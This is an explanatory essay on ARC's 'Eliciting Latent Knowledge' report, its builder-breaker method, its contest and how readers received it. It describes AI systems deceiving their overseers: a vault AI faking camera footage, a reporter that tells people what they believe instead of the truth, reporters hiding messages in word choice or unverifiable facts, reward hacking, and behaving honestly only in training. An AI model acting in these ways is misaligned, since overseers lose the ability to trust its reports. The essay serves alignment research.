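# ARC's "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" report: research published as a long informal Google Doc

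## What ARC published in December 2021, and the problem it poses

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report facts that it knows but that its human overseers cannot see. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and worked through a long series of possible solutions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published their report as a Google Doc that anyone with the link could read. The problem was still open in January 2025, according to LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of writing on the subject.

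### The authors and the release

ARC was less than eight months old when it published the report. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* dates Paul Christiano's announcement of the group to 27 April 2021. He had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*. The third author, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "collaborated extensively on writing this report", according to its first footnote.

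On 14 December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *ARC's first technical report* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers post and debate much alignment work. The post, which LessWrong estimated would take one minute to read, contained little more than a description of the problem, a link to the Google Doc, a note that ARC was hiring, and an invitation to ask questions. The team offered to answer them throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused", hoping that readers would learn enough to start doing such research themselves.

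Christiano also posted a job advertisement on the EA Forum that day. ARC said on its hiring page that the report was probably the best way to understand its work, and encouraged people to apply if they felt excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in it. Applicants did not need a research background. Since the report also showed applicants what the job involved, ARC had a practical reason to write for people who had never worked on alignment.

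### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robber, so an AI operates them.

The AI chooses its actions by forecasting. A trained model, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many candidate sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. Most of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, which is why the AI is useful. This complexity seems harmless as long as people can judge the result.

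But they judge the result on a screen. If a plan ends with the diamond gone and a fake picture in front of the camera, the predicted footage looks fine, so a search for plans with good-looking footage may well find one like this. Christiano and colleagues considered two ordinary remedies, but neither satisfied them. More sensors would help for a while, but a capable enough system might fool those too, and they disliked having to add sensors forever to protect the diamond from the security system. People could also refuse to build AIs that pick incomprehensible plans, but if such AIs work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

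ARC hoped to use information already inside the predictor. To forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. In that sense, ARC wrote, it "knows" that the picture is false. ARC therefore proposed adding a second output, the reporter, to the same network. The reporter would use the predictor's computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If its "no" were reliable, people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

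The reporter also needs training, on questions people can already answer. In the report's baseline strategy, a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and people label what happened. Training on these easy cases is meant to produce a reporter that also answers honestly in hard ones. But two very different reporters fit the easy cases perfectly. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person who saw the same video and actions would believe.

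Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the stopped robber and the open theft, but not a perfectly faked picture, because they can't tell it is fake. The training data therefore lacks the one kind of case that would distinguish the two reporters.

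To make this more exact, ARC assumed that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault" and "Inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's reasoning on them.

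Let $v$ be the video, $a$ the actions, $Q$ the question and $z$ everything the predictor has inferred. The direct translator computes some function $T(z, Q)$, and the human simulator computes $H(v, a, Q)$, the answer a person would give after seeing $v$ and $a$. The training label is also an answer a person gave after seeing $v$ and $a$, so it equals $H(v, a, Q)$ by construction. An ideal human simulator therefore always matches the label, while the direct translator fails to match it whenever the person is wrong. If people make even one mistake in the labels, training favours the simulator.

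Christiano and colleagues argued that nothing in the baseline strategy rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. They wanted a strategy that works even in the worst case. If the reporter were a human simulator, the vault would again have an incentive to tamper whenever doing so could fool a person, and asking the extra question would not help the owner.

### What the document looks like

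The report is about 252,000 characters long, or an estimated 41,000 words, the length of a short book. About 15,000 of those words are in the main text, 20,000 in the appendices and the rest in 114 footnotes. The appendices make up about 57% of the text without the footnotes and 48% with them.

The report is easier to read than these figures suggest. María Gutiérrez-Rojas drew illustrations for it, and in its announcement ARC credits her with "the good ones" and takes the blame for the ugly diagrams. Some passages make little sense without the pictures because they refer to blue and yellow nodes, or to the coloured and grey parts of a space of possible situations. The introduction lists the seven main sections, and each item ends with the word "more", which links to that section. Five of the seven sections open with a similar list, as do several subsections. ARC also warns that the appendix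 on learned optimizers (trained models that themselves carry out a search or a learning process) is hard to follow and "probably worth skipping" for anyone not already worried about the subject.

ARC calls "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" a "post" in the first sentence, a "report" soon after, and an "article" in some of the notes and appendices. The document is also not fully polished, and footnote 76 breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

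### Beside a conference paper

A typical machine-learning conference paper has an abstract, an introduction, a section on related work, a method, experiments, a conclusion and a list of references. The main text is usually limited to eight to ten pages, excluding appendices. Two years after ARC's report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* addressed the same problem in the usual empirical style. Its abstract describes 12 datasets and language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It also reports how well the best method recovered the right answer from a model's internal activity.

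In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano and colleagues argue from imagined cases, using a game in which a "builder" proposes training strategies and a "breaker" looks for situations that defeat them. They trained no model, ran no experiment, and proved no theorem. In a footnote, they compare the role of this method to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones.

The introduction largely serves as an abstract, though it is several times the usual length. Related work is covered in the last appendix, with a short pointer to it near the start. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no reference list and instead cites sources through links in the text, often to blog posts and forum discussions.

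An appendix gives a self-contained statement of the problem and is the part of the report closest to a conventional paper. It starts from an ordinary model $M_\theta$, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that scores its errors, and a training procedure that finds parameters with a low loss. The authors call this the unaligned benchmark. A solution to ELK consists of a modified model that does the same job and can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well on the original task. When asked $Q$, it must not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

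The problem depends on what it means to say a model "knows" something, and ARC acknowledged that it had no formal definition. The report gives seven informal criteria. Among other things, the question must concern something in the real world with observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation must track that thing in a way that helps the model do well. ARC did not offer these as necessary conditions, but if a case meets all seven and the model still gives the wrong answer, that is compelling evidence against the training strategy. Beyond that, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

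ARC did not expect to have a formal definition of knowledge before somebody solved the problem. It defended working without one on the grounds that existing strategies fail even in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. This seems fair for a report that mostly shows strategies failing, since clear failures can be recognised without an exact line between knowing and not knowing. But establishing that a model never holds back what it knows would require a much better account of what knowing is.

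The pseudocode in the appendices also makes ideas precise where that seemed useful. Some of it describes training penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and some describes a miniature world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In that world, the predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only total counts of cells over large areas and think in terms of objects that grow, flicker or move. With both ways of thinking written down, a reader can see what each reporter would compute. But the pseudocode is written to explain, not to run. One loop has the heading "do lots of times", and the function for the honest reporter in the Game of Life would crash if run as written, because its last line treats a single number as a table of values, though this mistake doesn't affect the argument.

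Other parts have no obvious place in a conference paper. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that if the authors were handed a powerful AI with almost no time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. It also includes personal odds. Christiano would have given "perhaps" a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

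### What the authors claimed

ARC did not claim to have solved the problem. Its announcement described the main contribution as "many possible approaches to the problem", together with a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important. None of the strategies in the main text holds up as a worst-case solution, although ARC thought that some of the counterexamples were far from watertight and that a few of the ideas deserved more work. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be well on the way to solving ELK, or at least to understanding clearly what makes it difficult.

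Christiano and his colleagues also did not claim to have discovered the problem. They wrote that many researchers had pointed to similar ones over the previous ten years, and that readers who found ELK important should give "significant epistemic credit" to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment group. Researchers there had worked on ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's. Christiano and his colleagues also cited an earlier discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky of essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI, they chose a new term, partly because they expected it to be more evocative for readers who think mainly about machine learning.

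## How the report argues: proposals and counterexamples

In the game that Christiano and colleagues play between builder and breaker, one plausible situation is enough to defeat a strategy, however unlikely it is. Each round has five steps, shown here with the baseline strategy for the SmartVault:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
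2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them, or showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

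If the scenario holds up, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise the breaker needs a new scenario. ARC's researchers hoped to find a strategy that looks sound on paper and is ready for experiments or, failing that, a test case that no strategy they can think of can handle and that makes them doubt ELK is possible at all.

### The earlier post

Christiano had already described this way of working in *My research methodology* (2021), where he addressed the broader problem of AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternated between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it fails. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no such story at 25–50%.

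The post works through three algorithms, each meant to repair the one before:

- People rate predicted videos, much as in the SmartVault, and the AI may find a plan that fakes them.
- AI assistants help people judge the plans by splitting hard questions into easier ones. But the AI may have learned a model of the world that nobody can split up this way.
- The training process searches only for models of the world that people can understand. It may settle on a very low-level model, with no account of how atoms relate to the things people care about.

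Christiano then found a flaw in his own third story. An AI can't simulate the world atom by atom if the computer running the simulation is part of that world. He changed the story to one about a model that is merely lower-level than human thinking, or just alien, and the same difficulty came back. This is an example of step five, since the objection was correct and ruled out one version of the scenario, but the algorithm still failed in the revised one.

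He compared the method to theoretical computer science, where researchers look for an input that makes an algorithm slow, and to early cryptography, where researchers who didn't yet have formal definitions of security told stories about how somebody might learn a secret. He admitted that a theorist can completely specify an input such as a graph, while nobody can do that for a story about the world.

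### Four rounds

The builder might object to the human simulator counterexample on the grounds that real neural networks don't reason with Bayes nets. The authors agreed, but thought a powerful model would probably do something similar some of the time. It would also be odd for a reporter to be honest about a messy predictor but not about a tidy one. The authors had also tried other simple test cases, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

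In one proposal, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets it right.

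The breaker responds with a better simulator, one that uses human concepts but makes the best inferences it can with them. It checks all 100 flaws and finds number 9. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the new labels give the translator no advantage. The two give different answers later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator can't report this because the human model doesn't include the idea.

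**AI help for human understanding.** The obvious fix is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could speed up science until human understanding keeps pace with the predictor. Several existing proposals aim at this, including debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge. The authors made a strong assumption in the builder's favor, that the assistants work and report their findings honestly.

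The report's counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors. It can settle on anything that predicts well, whereas science has to proceed by changes that people understand. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train.

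A solution to ELK can use only a little extra computation, so science might not catch up with what the AI has learned. The bad reporter then reasons as well as it can with the best human-understandable model that this computation allows. It passes every check that people and their assistants can make, but misses tampering that relies on anything beyond that model. The builder could win this round by showing that groups of humans can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, with a similar amount of computation. The authors accepted this as a legitimate move but did not see how to show it.

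**A penalty on computation time.** Better labels had not been enough, so the authors turned to features of the reporter itself. Let $L_{\text{answers}}$ measure the errors in a reporter's answers and $t$ the time it takes to give them. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much time counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same $L_{\text{answers}}$, and the faster one wins. The builder hopes that this is the direct translator. It only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator must run through the human's reasoning to answer even one question.

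But looking things up can take a lot of computation. If the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ nodes, an answer may depend on many of them, while the human net stays the same size. The builder can reasonably reply that working out what happened from a video can be extremely hard, and that the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow as the predictor gets larger.

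The breaker can only answer that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. Decoding an encrypted message is hard, for instance, but both reporters might fail at it equally. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. ARC could not rule out a clever set of questions on which translation is the quickest way to answer correctly, and left the matter for further research.

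They took other strategies through the same process:

| Strategy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | Their labels would then reflect what gradient descent can discover | The best model may have no place for familiar things such as diamonds, so people can't use it to label them |
| Penalise complicated reporters | The translator needs only the definitions of human concepts, not the whole human model | If the predictor is big enough, those definitions become more complicated than the human model |
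| Penalise reliance on late steps in the predictor's computation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | Once a robber has rigged the camera, it may be clear that people will see a diamond before it is clear whether the robber will take it |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | The translator fits one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video and the actions | The simulator can memorise a simple description of its predictor and talk nonsense when paired with any other |
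| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | The simulator considers each case separately | A bad reporter may find a cheap way to look consistent, though the authors were unsure of this |

### Keeping informal arguments honest

In most of these rounds, the builder starts with a rough idea that could become many different algorithms, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder adds details only if that proves difficult, giving the breaker a more specific proposal to attack.

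ARC allowed this vagueness as long as both players could make their claims more precise on request. The researchers compared it to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, expecting that somebody could formalise it. If they tried to make a counterexample precise and couldn't, they would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too much.

In a valid counterexample, the model must also understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond because the vault's AI will swap the real one for a convincing fake. If the model can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "in the room", then the answer "yes, the diamond is still in the room" meets all three conditions. A thief who replaces the diamond one atom at a time over many years would be a poor counterexample,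 because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

The authors show that they can be precise mainly in the Game of Life appendix. The humans in its example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they recognise objects such as the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. Every question is about how likely a certain object is to be in a certain place at a certain time.

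Let $w$ be a possible history of all the cells, $p(w)$ the probability that the predictor gives it, and $x(w)$ the counts that humans would see. Let $s$ be a history told in terms of objects, and $h(s \mid x)$ the probability that a human would give it after seeing counts $x$. The square brackets below equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The direct translator and the human simulator then answer

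$$T=\sum_w p(w)\,[\text{the cell pattern is in } w]$$

$$H=\sum_w p(w)\sum_s h(s \mid x(w))\,[\text{the object is in } s].$$

The translator looks for the pattern of cells that makes up the object. The simulator reduces the cells to counts and predicts what a human would conclude from them. If two arrangements of cells give the same counts over time, the simulator gives the same answer for both, even when only one contains the object.

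The example also supports the counterexamples to penalties on complexity and time. The translator has to store and check every cell in the pattern, so its complexity and running time grow in proportion to the object's size. ARC argued that the complexity and running time of human reasoning grow more slowly, because people think about whole objects and would count more coarsely as the objects got bigger. For large enough objects, the simulator is then both simpler and faster than the translator.

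The two reporters are very well defined here. The comparison of how much computation they need is less rigorous, because the authors assumed that some steps take little computation and stated, without deriving it, that one reporter's computation grows more slowly than the other's. This makes the counterexample believable but doesn't prove it.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

The authors worried that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on. They could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They could also use very simple examples, because a worst-case solution has to handle those too, and study problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to show in experiments.

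The last argument is now somewhat weaker, because researchers can observe a good deal of misbehaviour directly, though not yet in systems that are better than people at almost everything. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano mentions a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising would have to change for a model to try to take over the US government instead.

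Experiments can also test the idea behind the baseline strategy. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to stress-test methods that train on easy questions to get good answers to hard ones, along with methods that use no human labels. None of the methods did reliably well. This suggests that the trouble with training on easy questions is not confined to far-fetched cases, though it doesn't show that the models had become human simulators.

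A more basic objection is that people who work on alignment want to make disaster less likely, and the game doesn't measure that. A strategy that fails with almost any powerful predictor loses, and so does one that fails only with a very strange predictor, but anyone who had to deploy an AI tomorrow would want the second. Ranking strategies by how much they reduce the risk would seem more useful.

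The authors thought that even a failed search for a worst-case solution would produce methods worth using, and an appendix describes which ones they would combine in an emergency. In *My research methodology*, Christiano also wanted practical work to go on alongside the theory, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. The worst case is a poor standard for deciding what to deploy, but it seems a sensible one for deciding what to think about next, since each counterexample shows what is missing.

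The standard also depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". In a comment on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knew when a failure story was compelling enough to make him go back and look for a new algorithm. Shah asked what had changed, since people had raised much the same objection to iterated amplification (the approach with AI assistants) years before Christiano moved on from it.

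Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He had almost always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail. He had stayed with it because he thought it might work without too many big changes, and he saw no clear distinction between changing an algorithm and replacing it. So he had a strict rule for rejecting an algorithm, but he decided when to give up on an approach based on his own sense of what a solution would look like.

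Another commenter noted that the method becomes ordinary paranoia if the standard of plausibility is loose, and a study of typical cases if it is strict. Christiano saw plausibility as a spectrum and didn't think a firm line was necessary. In his view, researchers could keep going until the most plausible remaining failure was obviously absurd.

Deciding whether a counterexample is plausible takes judgment. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets aside a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary training methods should prevent it. This is surely reasonable, since without some such limit the breaker could always win by saying that the model met a situation nobody had thought of and behaved badly. A useful counterexample specifies which reporter training would find, why it would score well, and where it would fail. Even then, two careful people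 could disagree about whether it is plausible.

### The forecasts and what followed

ARC had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 and tried to speed it up with a contest that invited outsiders to play the builder.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano posted on 25 November 2022, returns to much the same problem, with a diamond, some cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. It proposes a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which means working out why a model normally gets good results, then flagging cases where it gets them for some other reason. A similar idea appears in an appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", where the authors called it vague but probably the most exciting idea they had.

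ARC then moved further from the original question. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a turn to the narrower goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. In 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

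The forecast for 2022 looks too optimistic. ARC had a new approach by then, but it had neither a solution nor a test case that explained why every solution must fail. Christiano's own estimate of a 25% chance of major progress within a year looks more accurate. Nobody can yet check his estimate of a roughly 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

In its latest statements, ARC does not claim to have solved ELK. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back as executive director, Christiano doesn't mention the problem by name, but he hopes to predict when a model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The earlier 50% was the chance that a solution exists at all, so the 10% does not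 revise it. If the current plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

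## What readers did with the report, and what they said of it

Readers started to influence the report while it was still a draft. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, asked why a few very basic steps mentioned in the draft wouldn't solve the problem, as he described in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). Christiano and colleagues hadn't explained what was wrong with these steps because they expected readers to see it. They had assumed that if a plan would fool a person watching the video, it would also fool a person who knew what actions the AI had taken and had as much AI help as possible. That assumption is far from obvious, and they changed the text to make it clearer. They thanked Karnofsky "especially" in the finished document.

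Cotra, a co-author, had a similar role. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, she said she had mainly tried to make the report accessible to a broader audience by making sure it answered her own "dumb questions". She logged about 100 hours on the project.

After publication, people took their questions to the forums, where ARC had invited them to ask anything. ARC's announcement drew 90 comments on LessWrong, and a later post about a contest drew more than a hundred. Karnofsky asked some more naive questions there, and one of them led to a minor clarification of the rules of the game.

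Another reader found a mistake on page 42, in the discussion of penalties on computation time. The report explained what it would take to ensure learning the "human simulator", the reporter its authors wanted to avoid. The reader asked whether they meant "direct translator". They did, and a copy of the document stored in May 2026 has the right term, though footnote 76 is still unfinished.

### The contest

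In January 2022, ARC began paying readers to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. An entry could earn $5,000 without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

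For entrants, ARC condensed its counterexamples into a list of nine features of an unfriendly world. In such a world, for example, the predictor's Bayes net is vastly larger than the human one, and after some kinds of tampering no further action will reveal that anything is wrong. A strategy had to work even if all nine features were present, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

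The list of counterexamples could also grow, which made the problem harder for later entrants. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might describe the idea in the comments along with a counterexample, and every later entry had to address that counterexample too. ARC began by awarding $11,000 for four proposals that readers had made before the contest, then added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

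Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and that ARC worried good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Xu gave a rough standard in the comments. If someone with a technical degree who had never worked on alignment could produce a decent proposal after ten hours with the report, ten hours of clearing up confusions and ten hours of trying ideas, Xu would consider them a "pretty good fit" for alignment research.

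ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was a board member. By the time the contest closed in mid-February, ARC had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

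Nobody won $50,000, but ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. Strangers who read the report had many of the same ideas as ARC, which is a good result for a document meant to teach a way of thinking, but the report was less successful as a way of finding new ideas. It may even have encouraged the convergence, because everybody started from the same examples.

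### Two lines of attack

Whether an entry won a prize or an honourable mention often depended on how hard it was for ARC to find a counterexample. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary between situations that look identical on camera, because the human simulator gives the same answer in all of them and the direct translator doesn't. But a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary without being any more honest. ARC considered this a counterexample it had already listed, so the best of these entries got $1,000.

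Other entrants tried to rule out random answers by requiring the reporter's answers to help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The reporter could meet this requirement without answering truthfully if it hid useful information in its choice of words. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so proposals with this flaw also got only an honourable mention.

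Some proposals blocked this trick by limiting the possible answers and checking that they fit together. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in made-up facts that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Entrants could avoid questions about the moon, but a suspected theft also leaves many details that the video doesn't settle. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, and awarded these proposals full prizes.

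Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth is the first to fit entirely between two frames of video. What happens in the room is almost the same as in the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine attempts, then switches to reporting that it is safe in the tenth.

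A training penalty could use this difference. Let $z$ again be everything the predictor has inferred, and let $R(z,Q)$ be the reporter's answer to a question with a numerical answer, such as the position of the diamond. One simple version of the penalty is

$$P=\sum_{(z,z')}\left|R(z,Q)-R(z',Q)\right|,$$

where the sum covers pairs of situations in which $z$ and $z'$ are very close. A reporter pays for changing its answer a lot when the predictor's internal state has changed only a little.

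ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a list of sentences but can greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator's answers must then change abruptly whenever the meaning does, and the human simulator may well be the smoother of the two.

The builder could respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. ARC wasn't sure that a smooth representation always exists, and small changes in the world can have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum might determine whether it crosses a ridge or rolls back, and therefore its position a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

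Both the proposal and the reply are short enough to follow without any training in machine learning.

### Was the report clear?

The LessWrong users Orpheus16 and Vaniver reviewed the Alignment Research Center's announcement as part of the site's retrospective on 2021 posts. Vaniver thought the report was very well made and very well explained, and ranked it among the year's most important posts for the growth of the AI safety community.

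Orpheus16 entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley, where people discussed their strategies over lunch and went on weekend retreats about ELK. One friend came to Berkeley to work on the problem and later became a research resident at Anthropic. Orpheus16 valued the report most for showing the builder and breaker at work, but found it too long and dense, and wanted more context, more real-world examples, a glossary and better captions.

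Karnofsky liked the report enough to urge other people to spend days on it, but warned them that it was "extremely dense" and "hasn't been optimized (or tested) for clarity". The second comment is a little harsh, since he had tested a draft himself and Cotra had worked on making it clearer.

These judgments are easier to reconcile when you know what each reader wanted. A reader can follow every step of an argument but be unable to keep all of it in mind, or understand the whole argument and still not know its purpose.

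Readers had the least trouble with the individual steps. Several of them described their experience in the comments on Karnofsky's post:

| Reader | Background | Time | How far they got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rohin Shah | Alignment researcher | About 5 hours on the report, 1 on a proposal | A rough proposal and a counterexample to it |
| Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education, but many conversations with Christiano | 20–30 hours in total | Proposals that ARC valued at $15,000 |
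| Ben West | Manager with some machine-learning experience | About a week | A strategy that survived the report's counterexamples to similar ones, but fell to a close variant |
| Chris Maloof | Software engineer with almost no machine-learning experience | About 8 hours | Followed the first part easily, and much of the rest with difficulty |

Karnofsky's 20 to 30 hours include time he spent inventing proposals, some of it on walks. He estimated that reading the report took several hours, and he skipped some of the appendices. He sometimes found the pseudocode and the Game of Life example clearer than the Bayes net diagrams.

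Several readers had trouble with the strategy in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. A LessWrong reader couldn't tell what its central function was supposed to do. A forum member who wrote a long summary of the report said they were unsure about the strategy, and a reader of that summary was confused by it too.

The report was harder to take in as a whole. A third reviewer on LessWrong called it extremely thorough and well crafted, but gave up after the first few pages because they took so much effort. But one reader who was used to seeing single steps of Christiano's thinking in his posts felt that the report finally showed how they fitted together. People could apparently grasp the whole argument if they were willing to spend a working day or more on it.

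The report's purpose was its least clear part. Orpheus16 had heard people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, how anyone would get the predictor, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent. The report has an introduction and ends by discussing why ELK matters, but that discussion comes after two long series of strategies. Orpheus16 compared the report, a little unfairly, to a paper without an introduction or a discussion. After publication, Christiano was still answering questions about how ARC planned to use ELK.

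The third reviewer thought *My research methodology* was a better place to start, because it shows the reasoning that led Christiano to the problem. A review of that post made much the same comparison, and added that the report spends about ten times as much space on one idea. The two opinions may not be independent, since the third reviewer had also reviewed *My research methodology*.

Even the running example could mislead people about the problem. One group that discussed the report took the robber to be the enemy, when the worry is that the AI will fool its owner. Some contest readers proposed better sensors, such as a chip in the diamond that sends signed messages, or a plexiglass box with sensors inside. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" explains near the beginning why ARC didn't want to rely on more sensors.

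Almost all of this evidence comes from forum members and contest entrants, who were already interested in alignment. Several knew the authors. Someone who closed the document after ten minutes had little reason to write about it, so the reviewer who reported doing this was probably one of many.

The prize money makes it even harder to judge the writing by how many people engaged with it. In the about three weeks before the contest, readers made at least four proposals that ARC thought worth paying for. In the next six weeks, with up to $50,000 on offer, ARC received 197 proposals. The first figure leaves out any that ARC didn't think worth paying for, but the difference is large enough that the money must have mattered. Orpheus16 pointed to two other causes, a recent push to bring people into the field and a shortage of concrete problems for them to work on.

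### Retellings

Readers also wrote shorter versions for each other. The long summary was less than a fifth as long as the report and left out the Bayes nets. Its author thought that the report's length put some people off and that they could understand most of it from a summary. In an appendix to his post, Karnofsky explained the problem mostly through excerpts from the report.

The blogger Scott Alexander went further in July 2022 with *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, which starts with language models instead of the report's vault. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a simple model may answer that the mirror breaks, while a more advanced one may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because that is how such texts usually go on. People can train the model on examples of true and false answers, but if they label even one wrongly, the training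 again favours telling them what they believe. The post introduces the diamond only after explaining this difficulty.

Alexander's essay covers three of the report's dozen or so strategies: letting a human run the vault, penalising complicated reporters, and penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. To illustrate the last, he imagined testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese or Klingon. An honest translator would be confused, while a fraud would carry on as before. He gave page numbers for the report, but the essay makes sense without it.

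He also addressed the confusion about the thief, who in his version tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera. He warned readers not to think of this as the thief outwitting the AI. The AI may be able to stop the theft, but it gets just as good a rating for letting the trick succeed.

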